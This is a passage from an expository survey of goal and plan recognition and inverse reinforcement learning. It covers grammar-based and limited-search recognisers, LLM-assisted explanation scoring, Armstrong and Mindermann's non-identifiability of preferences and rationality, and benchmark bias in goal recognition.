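Five years after their traffic network, Pynadath and Wellman described a method that builds plans from grammar rules. Just as an English grammar expands a sentence into phrases and phrases into words, a driving grammar can expand "drive" into "pass, then drive", and "pass" into "move left, then move right". Each rule in an ordinary probabilistic grammar has a fixed probability. *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* instead makes the probability depend on the current state, which includes the traffic and the driver's mental state (preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness).

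Each action changes the state, and the new state affects the next choice. For example, a driver who has decided to move left waits for a safe gap, then moves over about a metre at a time. If the slow car in front changes lanes before the driver has finished moving over, the driver has less reason to continue, and the rule for giving up becomes the most probable.

The observer can also use the same rules to infer facts about the driver from the driver's actions. In an invented example, a driver behind a slow lorry moves left 40% of the time if their exit is far away, but only 5% of the time if it is next. If the observer initially considers both cases equally likely, seeing the car move left makes her 89% sure that the driver isn't about to leave the highway.

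The full traffic model has 40 rules and 15 features of the state. A general-purpose network for it would have to track more than $10^{25}$ numbers at each step. Pynadath and Wellman avoid this by storing the probabilities for each level of the plan separately, and their program updates its conclusions in about one second on a workstation of the time. They don't report how often those conclusions are right.

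The hidden features account for most of the computing time, because the time grows with the square of the number of combinations they can take. The traffic model had 18 combinations at each step. Adding one more hidden yes-or-no fact about the driver would double that to 36 and roughly quadruple the time.

Pynadath and Wellman therefore leave most beliefs out of the state and build them into the rules. For example, the rules give a driver at the intended exit a small chance of starting to pass, to allow for drivers who haven't noticed the exit. This works for a momentary lapse but not for a lasting false belief, because the program applies the rule afresh each time and keeps no record that this driver missed the last sign too. The program also can't use direct evidence about a plan, such as a driver in a convoy announcing a lane change over the radio.

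### Following an actor who plans a little at a time

Someone has to write the rules of a grammar, and a planner that looks for complete plans may do a lot of work on goals that turn out to be irrelevant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method avoids both problems by using the model described earlier. In that model, the actor searches for a while, follows a partial plan and then searches again, so the observer only has to plan as far ahead as the actor does.

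1. She starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns the actor a goal. In the main tests there were ten for every possible goal.
2. For each hypothesis, she simulates a short search from the actor's current situation. The search budget is random and averages 38 situations in these tests, so the result is often only part of a plan.
3. She uses the partial plan to predict the situation after the actor's next action.
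4. After seeing what happens, she multiplies the weight of the hypothesis by the probability of that observation, given the prediction.
5. If the partial plan has steps left, she continues with it. If it has run out, or the situation is one it didn't anticipate, she simulates another search.

The probability of a goal is its share of the total weight. For example, suppose there are ten equally weighted hypotheses for each of three gems, and the actor steps north. If eight of the blue hypotheses, two of the yellow and none of the red predicted that step, blue has a probability of about 80% and yellow about 20%.

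Although the tests allow for slight errors in observing the actor's position, a hypothesis that puts the actor one square away from its true position loses weight by a factor of about 3,000 relative to a correct one. After a few steps, a handful of hypotheses may hold most of the weight. The program then copies the hypotheses with high weight and drops those with low weight. It can also revive a discarded goal if the actor comes near it, or replan from the moment a hypothesis went wrong. The main accuracy tests did not use this replanning, which is slow and hard to tune, but the examples of failed plans needed it.

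The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when an actor who planned imperfectly was three quarters of the way along its path, and the average time per step. The cost-based method here is a variant of Ramírez and Geffner's that compares each plan with the lowest-cost plan for the same goal. The third method calculates a complete Boltzmann-rational policy for every goal in advance.

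| Problem | Limited search | Cost-based | Boltzmann policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi, 3 goals | 67%, 2.3 s | 100%, 7.7 s | 92%, 0.2 s |
| Doors, keys and gems, 3 goals | 70%, 0.9 s | 83%, 3.1 s | 33%, 133 s |
| Spelling words with blocks, 5 goals | 97%, 4.4 s | 100%, 39 s | 53%, 61 s |
| Attacking servers, 20 goals | 80%, 27 s | 100%, 330 s | 5%, 1,040 s |

The cost-based method is the most accurate in every row, but its running time is a serious problem when there are many goals. The Boltzmann method works well for the taxi problem, which has only 125 possible situations. It does no better than guessing on the gem and server problems, because the program couldn't finish calculating the policies.

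These averages don't test the main advantage of limited search, since an actor can't fail permanently in most of the problems. In the earlier example of the actor who wastes a key and can never reach the blue gem, the cost-based method found no plan for reaching that gem and gave all three gems equal probability. In a second failed attempt, it concluded that the actor wanted the only gem still in reach. In both cases, the limited-search method correctly inferred that the actor wanted the blue gem.

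People seem to make similar inferences. In a pilot study with at most eight participants and ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed, the method's probabilities correlated with people's judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their program on plans that five people made. The program ranked the true goal first in 79% of the gem problems and 73% of the word problems, so it doesn't require the actor to use exactly the kind of search it assumes.

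### What inside information adds

All these methods need a description of what the actor did, and that description can contain information about the actor's mind. For example, "walks towards the cow", unlike "walks north", includes a guess about why the actor is walking. Rabkina, Kantharaju and colleagues (2020), in *Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents*, tested how much this matters using Alex, a program that gathers ingredients and makes food in the video game Minecraft. The observer has to work out which of up to seven foods Alex is trying to obtain.

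They compared two recognisers. PANDA-REC uses a planner and a handwritten description of how Alex breaks tasks into smaller ones. AToM, short for Analogical Theory of Mind, learns from examples with known goals and looks for the past example most similar to the new one. The researchers gave both of them three levels of information:

- **Full:** the list of actions that Alex planned.
- **Partial:** Alex's own report of the actions it carried out, including what it was moving towards or looking at.
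- **External:** the same actions without those details, as an onlooker would see them.

| Information about Alex | PANDA-REC | AToM |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Partial | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| External, with a model made for partial information | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| External, with a model made for external information | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The scores are the share of goals each recogniser identified correctly. Guessing would score between 0.14 and 0.24.

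PANDA-REC scored lowest with the external record because its description of how to get chicken required Alex to move towards a chicken, while the record showed only movement towards a location. The program therefore couldn't recognise that goal. When the researchers removed the animals from the description, the score returned to 0.63, the same as with partial information. So once the model suited the data, knowing what Alex was looking at made no difference to PANDA-REC's score. Seeing Alex's plan did make a difference, because Alex often departed from it.

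Rabkina and colleagues conclude that reasoning about other minds is key to recognising goals when inside information is limited. The results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because in most of the tests AToM had learned from 90 labelled examples of Alex's behaviour, while PANDA-REC had none. A program that had only learned Alex's habits could do well without representing any beliefs or desires. Both recognisers were also given complete records, so the scores don't measure how early either could have recognised the goal.

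In PANDA-REC, one unexplained action can also rule out a goal. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cook who picks up an onion, chops it and then picks up a plate. If no way of making soup in the model involves a plate, a recogniser of this type rejects soup altogether. The paper's alternative assigns a Boltzmann probability, based on cost, to each way of breaking down a task and allows for actions unrelated to the goal, so soup becomes less likely but remains possible. In tests on two standard sets of problems, it recognised goals better than the earlier method.

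Their model also accounts for the observer not knowing how much of the plan the actor has completed. Suppose the observer has seen two actions that could begin either a four-step plan or a nine-step plan. If the actor is equally likely to be at any stage, including not having started, the chance of having done exactly two steps is 1 in 5 for the short plan and 1 in 10 for the long one. The observation therefore favours the short plan by 2 to 1.

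### Using language models to suggest and score explanations

Every recogniser so far chooses from a supplied list of goals. That is reasonable in a game with seven foods, but a person tidying a kitchen could have almost any goal. A language model can generate goals that nobody listed in advance.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a way to teach a robot a task using one to three demonstrations. In one task, a person puts utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. The robot sees the demonstrations but not this description. A model that handles both images and text proposes several explanations, written as short computer programs that can each produce goals and constraints for a new scene. A planner then estimates how sensible the person's actions would have been if each explanation were true. The model uses these estimates to propose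 better explanations, and the process repeats.

An explanation's score depends on whether the demonstration satisfies it and on how likely it makes the demonstration compared with other things the person could have done. For example, "put some things in the pot" fits what the person did, but it doesn't explain why they bothered to sort the utensils by size.

Zandonati and colleagues measured how often the robot completed the task with new objects and layouts. After one demonstration, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems that used a similar model and a planner without this scoring, and after three it was 28 points higher. This is good evidence that checking the suggestions against a planner helps. It is less direct evidence about the inferences, since a robot can succeed with a slightly wrong explanation or fail with the right one. The robot could only pick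 up, move and place objects, so it couldn't carry out an explanation that involved pouring or pushing. The planner can only score what the model suggests, so if the model never suggests the true purpose, the robot will choose a wrong explanation.

A language model can also replace the planner that scores the explanations. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a person and a robot building a structure from coloured blocks. Each has a picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and neither can see the other's. For each picture the person might have, a language model predicts what they would do. The model then compares these predictions with what the person has done and gives each picture a probability. This follows the logic of inverse planning without calculating the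 best plan for every possible picture.

Five graduate students worked with the robot in a pilot study. They needed fewer steps, and trusted the robot more afterwards, when it inferred their goals than when it used the same system without goal inference. It also did better on both measures than a robot trained by trial and error. The comparison with the reduced system is more useful because it isolates the effect of goal inference. But steps and trust measure teamwork, and the robot might have improved the teamwork without identifying the right picture. The probabilities also come from a language model's judgment of how well the actions fit, so a picture it rates at 80% may not be correct 80% of the time. Mangalindan and colleagues leave physical facts to a separate program, which checks every move and rejects any that would leave a block unsupported.

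### Whether the right beliefs lead to the right predictions

An observer may infer someone's beliefs correctly and still predict the wrong plan, because the prediction also depends on what the person wants and how they choose. The simulation by Shvo and colleagues doesn't test the whole process, from inferring beliefs to predicting a plan, because the researchers supplied the belief.

Doering and colleagues come closer with a trained neural network that is not a language model. It infers a simulated pedestrian's beliefs and preferences, then predicts the destination from those inferences and the path so far. The pedestrian's past trips affect the prediction only through the inferences, so an observer can change an inferred belief and see how the prediction changes. Doering and colleagues point out that a language model asked for a prediction doesn't normally provide a belief that an observer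 can edit this way.

The program predicted destinations better than a similar network that was given the same trips but never learned to infer beliefs or preferences. This suggests that learning about mental states helps, although the gain could come mostly from the preferences. A third network learned to infer both but could also use the past trips directly when predicting the destination. The program was about as accurate as this network, so making predictions depend on explicit beliefs didn't reduce accuracy much or clearly improve it.

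Changing the inferred preferences correctly shifted the predicted destinations towards places of the newly preferred kind. Changing the beliefs worked less well. When the researchers set the pedestrian to believe a place was closed, the program lowered the probability of going there, but "in a complex way". The correct probability is zero, because pedestrians in the simulation never set out for a place they think is closed. The program had learned only that they are less likely to go to such places.

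## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal both preferences and rationality

An observer who uses any of these methods has to assume something about how the actor decides before she can infer what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that she can't learn both from behaviour alone, even if she knows everything the actor would ever do. She therefore can't remove the risk of a wrong assumption by watching the actor for longer.

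Armstrong and Mindermann divide the actor into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner includes all the actor's biases and mistakes. They suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so she can learn nothing more by watching. She still has to work out which planner and which reward function produced it.

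### Every preference fits every policy

Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function, including $R$.

Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Suppose Alice can make coffee or juice, and always makes coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate explanations that would fit any other policy just as well.

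| Explanation | Reward for coffee | Reward for juice | How Alice decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Makes coffee whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy planner, reversed reward | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Under the greedy explanation, every mistake counts as a preference. If Alice were half asleep one Sunday and made juice by accident, the explanation would imply that she wanted juice that Sunday.

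The anti-greedy explanation is one case of a more general construction. If a planner and a reward function fit the policy, so does a second pair, in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the signs back before it plans. Under the second pair, the actor pursues the opposite of what it wants, with the same skill and the same mistakes as under the first.

If the robot only wants to predict Alice's next drink, it doesn't matter which explanation is true, because they all predict coffee. But the robot can't help her without knowing what she wants. Suppose the drink she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1. Compared with serving the right drink, a robot that always serves coffee loses 2 if she wants juice, and one that tosses a coin loses 1 on average whichever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever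 a helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

Reward functions can be ambiguous even when the observer knows the planner. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the observer can always fit a Boltzmann-rational actor's policy by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. In a task with several steps, the observer may then conclude that the actor enjoys each step when it cares only about the result. Observing the actor in other environments can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the rewards up to a constant. But more environments don't help if the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores rewards can produce any behaviour in those environments too.

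### Why the simplest explanation may be a bad one

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer makes the problem worse by preferring simpler explanations in order to rule out the degenerate ones, which seem contrived. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

Any explanation that fits contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent explanation needs only the policy and a short instruction to follow it regardless of reward, so it is close to the minimum:

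$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program, $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner, $(p,R)$ is any explanation that fits, and $c$ is the extra code needed for the conversion. The same argument works for the other two degenerate explanations.

Suppose, for illustration, that the indifferent explanation takes 1,010 bits and a realistic account of Alice's tastes and biases takes 1,300. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so it would favour the indifferent one by $2^{290}$ to 1. Even if the shortest program for the policy works by planning towards rewards, the indifferent explanation could include that whole program and still describe Alice as wanting nothing.

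Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation is longer. They point out that biases are detailed. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. A realistic explanation therefore has to include judgements that the policy doesn't settle. The disagreement might instead mean that there is no single correct explanation.

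The reversed explanation is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Replacing "highest" with "lowest" and changing the signs of the rewards turns a program for the original explanation into one of almost the same length for the reversed explanation. Simplicity therefore gives the observer little reason to think that Alice likes coffee rather than hates it.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is just the character "0". Switching languages changes every length by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as you like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as reversing signs need little extra code. Defining "reasonable" in general is an open problem.

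One reviewer, in the reviews NIPS (2018) published with the paper, objected that the argument means little if the allowance for extra code is large, and asked for an upper limit. The objection is fair, since even ten bits change the prior odds by a factor of about 1,000. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold. That claim is most convincing for the reversed explanation, because ordinary programming languages treat "highest" and "lowest" alike.

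Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold when simplicity depends on running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard cases, but an observer could still use the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

In Bayesian terms, the observer needs a prior over planners before she can calculate how likely the policy is under a given reward function:

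$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that $P(p)$, or some other restriction on planners and rewards, has to rest on assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts alone can't establish what ought to be. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

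### Beliefs depend on preferences and a decision rule

Beliefs raise the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want to win and, because her cards are strong, believe that she will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and, because he seems confident, believe that he has the better hand. Either combination of belief and preference explains the call.

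Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, describe an agent by its beliefs, its preferences and a rule for deciding under uncertainty. The observer looks for a combination that fits both the agent's actions and what she already knows. She can infer the agent's beliefs, but the result depends on the preferences and decision rule she has assumed.

*Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* (Brafman and Tennenholtz) gives the example of a robot looking for a can that may be on the left, in the middle or on the right. The robot wants to travel as little as possible and chooses the route whose worst case is shortest. It sets off to the left, but not straight towards any of the three places. If it had only one place in mind, it would head directly there, and if it thought all three were possible, it would keep nearer the middle. An observer can therefore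 infer that it thinks the can is on the left or in the middle, and predict that it will keep going until it is close enough to see which. But if the robot had some other reason to take that path, the observer would learn nothing from it about the can.

*On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) shows how much a choice depends on the decision rule. In its example, the two uncertain states are sun and rain, and four rules each lead to a different choice from the same table of values.

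| Option | Value if sunny | Value if rainy | Rule that chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | Smallest possible regret |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | Smallest possible ratio of the best available value to the value received |
| 3 | 30 | 21 | Best worst case |
| 4 | 70 | 1 | Best best case |

Regret is the difference between what the actor gets and the most it could have got in that weather. Option 1 has a regret of 10 in the sun and 11 in the rain, and every other option has a regret of at least 20 in one or the other.

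An observer who sees only that the actor chose option 1 cannot tell whether the actor is minimising regret or choosing the option with the best worst case. The second rule would also lead to option 1 if the actor's values were the regrets with a minus sign, making option 1 worth −10 in the sun and −11 in the rain. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with suitable values, each of the first three rules can produce any behaviour that either of the other two can.

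Beliefs become testable once the observer fixes the actor's values and decision rule. Brafman and Tennenholtz give exact conditions under which some set of beliefs would explain the choices of an actor that judges each option by its worst case, and some behaviour doesn't meet them. If the observer can choose the values freely, though, beliefs about which states are more plausible don't let her explain any choices she couldn't explain without them.

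Sometimes it is reasonable to treat an agent's values as known. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who can be assumed to want to win. The researchers inferred from where the players aimed their serves how the players believed each direction affected their chances of winning. To do this, the researchers also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

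### The principle of charity

Philosophers had already met a similar problem in interpreting language. Whether someone accepts a sentence depends on what they believe and on what they take the words to mean, and an interpreter who doesn't know their language knows neither. Donald Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's standards, and to work out the meanings from that assumption.

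David Lewis applied charity to desires as well. He proposed that an interpreter should attribute to a person the beliefs and desires that someone with that person's evidence and training ought to have, and that these should give good reasons for the person's actions. This allows for reasonable mistakes. The traveller with the old map ought to believe that the missing road exists, because the map is the traveller's evidence. In Daniel Dennett's version, the interpreter treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and checks whether this predicts what it does.

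All three approaches would rule out the explanation that Alice always pursues the opposite of what she wants. But that explanation predicts her behaviour just as well as the explanation that she pursues what she wants, so predictive accuracy can't be the reason for ruling it out. The interpreter has to assume some degree of rationality before inferring her preferences.

Overestimating an agent's rationality also causes mistakes about its preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. An observer who assumes that every action serves the actor's preferences would conclude that the smoker simply wants to smoke.

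### What other evidence can rule out

The theorem concerns behaviour alone, and observers usually have other evidence. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a simple proof that more of the same evidence doesn't help. If two worlds would produce the same records but require different actions, any method that uses only those records must choose the same way in both. Its chances of being right in the two worlds can't add up to more than 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Observers could tell the worlds apart with a reliable statement, an experiment or a justified restriction on the possibilities.

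Speaking is also behaviour, so asking Alice what she likes helps only if the robot assumes that what people say reflects what they want. If the robot thinks she would answer correctly 95% of the time, then her saying that she likes coffee multiplies the odds that she does by 19. But an Alice who hated coffee and always did the opposite of what she wanted would also say that she liked it, because she would want to say that she hated it.

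Her training and what she can see are evidence in the same way. If Alice has learned to use the press and remembers how, the robot can reject the idea that she makes coffee because she can't make juice. If the oranges are in plain view, it's unlikely that she makes coffee because she thinks there are none. These facts help only if Alice acts on her beliefs. The indifferent planner makes coffee whatever Alice has learned or seen, so no fact of this kind can rule it out.

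An observer could infer the actor's preferences more directly by knowing how she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two programs for the poker player. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates the chance from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. An observer who could read the program would know whether the player wanted the money or her opponent's affection. The observer would still have to assume that a variable named as the chance of winning represents that chance, and a human brain has no named variables.

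An observer could also watch how the player bets when she knows her opponent's cards. If she bets only when she is ahead, she probably wants to win. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work for a human player, but point out that people who reason this way already make many normative assumptions.

These assumptions are much weaker than perfect rationality. Most observers would reasonably accept that people usually answer simple questions honestly and notice a bowl of fruit in front of them. But agreement between several kinds of evidence can't prove the assumptions, because a single rule, "always do the opposite", could reverse what all the evidence implies.

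### Learning preferences and biases together

In practice, researchers restrict the possible planners and then infer the planner and the preferences together. Evans and colleagues do this for agents who may have false beliefs and discount the future hyperbolically. In one of their examples, someone taking the shortest route to a vegetarian café goes into a donut shop on the way.

Suppose a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its full value, and the donut is worth 10. At the start, the donut is four steps away and the café six. Near the shop, the donut is one step away and the café three. The walker will set out for the café if it is worth more than 14, but will give in to the donut if the café is worth less than 20. The detour therefore suggests that the walker likes the café more, though not overwhelmingly more. Evans and colleagues' model reaches a similar conclusion if the walker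 doesn't foresee the temptation. A walker who does foresee it may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

In another test, the walker chose donuts on two trips and the café on one, taking the long way round. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A model without this kind of temptation inferred that the walker preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split.

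When 71 other people wrote explanations of single trips, many mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing about a closer donut shop. The model's three highest-scoring types of explanation matched theirs. This result shows that people consider biases and false beliefs when they explain behaviour, but it can't show that their explanations were right, because the walker was imaginary. The model avoids the problem of reversed preferences because none of its possible actors pursues the opposite of what they want.

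Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid listing the biases in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate the actor's planner, assuming that the actor plans the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone isn't enough, because the network could still learn reversed preferences. They therefore tested adding either the assumption that the observer knows the actor's rewards in some tasks or the assumption that the actor is close to optimal. For the second, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner.

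The experiment used 12 simulated actors on small grids, and half of the actors made random errors. The table gives the average reward, as a share of the maximum, that an optimal planner would earn by acting on the inferred preferences.

| Method | Actors without random errors | Actors with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network assumes the actor is optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
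| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learns both, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% |
| Learns both, with no such starting point | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning with a fixed model | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was safer than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues conclude that replacing an exact planner with a neural network hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. This was true for actors who made no random errors, but for the others, exact planning with a fixed model did much worse than learning.

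The method with no starting point illustrates the theorem well. When the actor was optimal, the preferences this method inferred were almost useless, even though it predicted 72% of the actor's moves on new grids with the walls rearranged, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner.

A bias that the observer knows about can even make preferences easier to infer. Chan and colleagues describe an actor who can risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational actor stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice doesn't show which it prefers. An optimistic actor takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

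However, knowing the bias doesn't always help. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally doesn't contain enough information about their preferences to identify the best policy for them.

Inferring preferences is also harder when the actor is still learning what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, compare two assumptions about such actors. If the observer assumes only that the actor's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, she can learn which option is best but not how much better it is. Someone who settles on coffee may prefer it slightly or strongly. If she instead assumes that the actor approaches Boltzmann rationality with a known β, she can also recover the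 size of the preference from how often the actor chooses each option. An actor who chooses coffee 73% of the time values it 1 unit more than juice if β is 1, but half a unit more if β is 2.

The observer can also ask for new evidence. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot requests extra demonstrations of parts of a task that the person seems to have neglected. It assumes that the person has the same preferences in both sets of demonstrations but paid more attention in the second. Without that assumption, the robot couldn't tell whether the person had been careless the first time or had changed their mind.

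*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not specify a planner. Instead, the observer states in advance how far the actor might fall short of the best policy, and looks for the set of reward functions consistent with that limit. A tight enough limit excludes the reversed explanation, since an actor who does well by one set of preferences does very badly by the opposite set. But the observer can't find the right limit by watching the actor, because how far it falls short depends on what it wants, which she doesn't yet know.

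## How far the answer moves when the rationality theory is wrong

Suppose an actor on Lang's map is at A and wants to reach either G or H. A friend of the actor has told the observer that the actor is probably going to G, so the observer gives G a probability of 0.9 and H 0.1. The actor then goes to F, which is on the shortest route to H and on the longest of the three sensible routes to G.

The friend's report points to G and the move points to H. To weigh them, the observer multiplies the prior odds by the move's likelihood ratio, using each theory's first-move probabilities.

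| Theory | Likelihood ratio for H over G | Probability of H after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Three routes equally likely | 1 | 0.10 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 9.4 | 0.51 |
| Boltzmann, β = 3 | 423 | 0.98 |
| Cheapest plans only | Unlimited | 1 |

The theory therefore determines how much weight an action carries relative to evidence about the actor's mind. In the top row, the move carries no weight. At β = 3, G remains the most probable only if the friend's report alone makes it more than 99.8% probable. If actors only ever take the optimal route, G remains possible only if the report makes it certain.

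The answers differ this much because the two kinds of evidence conflict. If the friend had named H with the same confidence, the probability of H would be between 0.90 and 1 under all four theories, and the observer wouldn't need to know which theory was right.

An observer who always guesses G will be right 90% of the time. One who assumes that β is 1 or 3 will guess H after a move to F and G otherwise. Her accuracy depends on how the actor really chooses.

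| How the actor really chooses | Always guesses G | Guesses H after F, otherwise G |
|---|---|---|
| Three routes equally likely | 90% | 63% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Boltzmann, β = 3 | 90% | 99.8% |

Overrating the actor's rationality can thus be worse than not watching at all, while underrating it throws away good evidence.

Even a theory that is nearly right can mislead the observer about rare moves. At β = 3, an actor heading for G should go through F about once in 425 trips. Suppose this actor likes the view from F and goes that way once in 50 trips. The observer could watch dozens of trips without noticing the difference, but using the true rate would cut the likelihood ratio from 423 to 50 and the probability of H from 0.98 to 0.85. Rare moves affect the result most, and the observer has had the least chance to check their probabilities.

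### Growing more confident as the actor wastes moves

Inefficient actors cause a further problem for Ramírez and Geffner's formula, which turns a difference in plan cost into a likelihood. Masters and Sardina prove that if an actor wastes the same amount of effort whichever goal it has, the formula gives an even higher probability to the goal that already looked most likely.

Take two equally likely goals, X and Y, with β = 1. Suppose the actor's path so far saves one move if its goal is X and none if its goal is Y. The formula gives X a probability of 0.59. The actor then walks in a circle, which has nothing to do with either goal and adds two moves to either journey, yet the probability of X rises to 0.69. A second circle raises it to 0.73.

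This happens because a likelihood can't exceed 1. When a path is efficient for both goals, both likelihoods are fairly close to 1, so their ratio favours X only slightly. Wasted moves lower both likelihoods, and the ratio grows towards its limit, which is $e^{\beta}$ when X leads by one move.

A rival formula by Vered and colleagues fails differently, by favouring the more distant goal when the actor wastes enough moves. It scores each goal by dividing the cost of the best plan for reaching it by the cost of the best such plan that includes the actor's actions so far. Suppose one goal is 2 moves away and another is 10, and the actor steps towards the nearer one, which adds 2 moves to a trip to the other. The scores are 2/2 and 10/12, so the nearer goal leads with a probability of 0.55. If the actor then wastes 10 moves, the scores become 2/12 and 10/22, and the farther goal leads with 0.73.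 Masters and Sardina prove that enough waste always has this effect.

Their formula removes the ceiling by using $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ as each goal's score, where Δ is again the difference in cost. It also lowers β as the actor's rationality score falls. In their test, an actor sets off efficiently towards one of three goals and then keeps looping back to the same spot. The table gives the probability of the goal it first headed for.

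| Visits to the spot | Ramírez and Geffner, β = 1 | Ramírez and Geffner, β = 0.1 | Masters and Sardina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

After ten visits, the adjusted formula gives the three goals almost equal probabilities, which seems right for an actor who is going nowhere. When the priors are equal, the adjustment never changes the ranking of the goals, so if the wrong goal is ahead, it stays ahead and the observer is just less sure of it. When the priors differ, a lower β also restores the influence of evidence such as the friend's report.

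Whoever builds the system still has to choose a number with this method. Ramírez and Geffner let the builder choose β, and their own code sets it to 1. Masters and Sardina calculate β, but the builder must choose the power that controls how fast it falls. They set that power to 2 in their test.

The score can also miss a conflict with other evidence, because it considers only the goal that makes the actor look most rational. Going from A to F is the start of a perfect trip to H, so the actor in the opening example scores 1 and β stays at 1, whatever the friend said. The formula then gives H a probability of 0.86. With the same β, Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives 0.45, and the Boltzmann rule gives 0.51 if the observer applies it to whole routes and 0.49 if she applies it to single moves. If an observer reports only that she used β = 1, readers therefore cannot reproduce her answer or tell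 which goal she thinks is more likely.

### Tests that share the recogniser's assumptions

Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues point out in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) that tests of goal recognisers usually don't include actors who plan in different ways. Good test scores are therefore less reassuring. Most researchers use the problems that Ramírez and Geffner released, or variations on them. Planning programs that search in similar ways produced the actors' plans, so a recogniser might do well because it suits the way those programs search. The tests also don't check whether a recogniser can identify the same goal from several different plans.

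Abdelwahed and colleagues generated five plans for each goal. They measured a recogniser's resilience by the share of these plans from which it identifies the goal. In one problem, the actor stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and the recogniser sees half of the actor's actions. A recogniser that looks for landmarks, the facts that every plan for a goal must make true, identified the word from only one plan in five.

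The next table gives this recogniser's precision, which is the share of the goals it selected that were correct. Here a goal counts as recognised only if the program succeeds on enough of that goal's plans.

| Share of actions observed | At least 1 plan of 5 | At least 3 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
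| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

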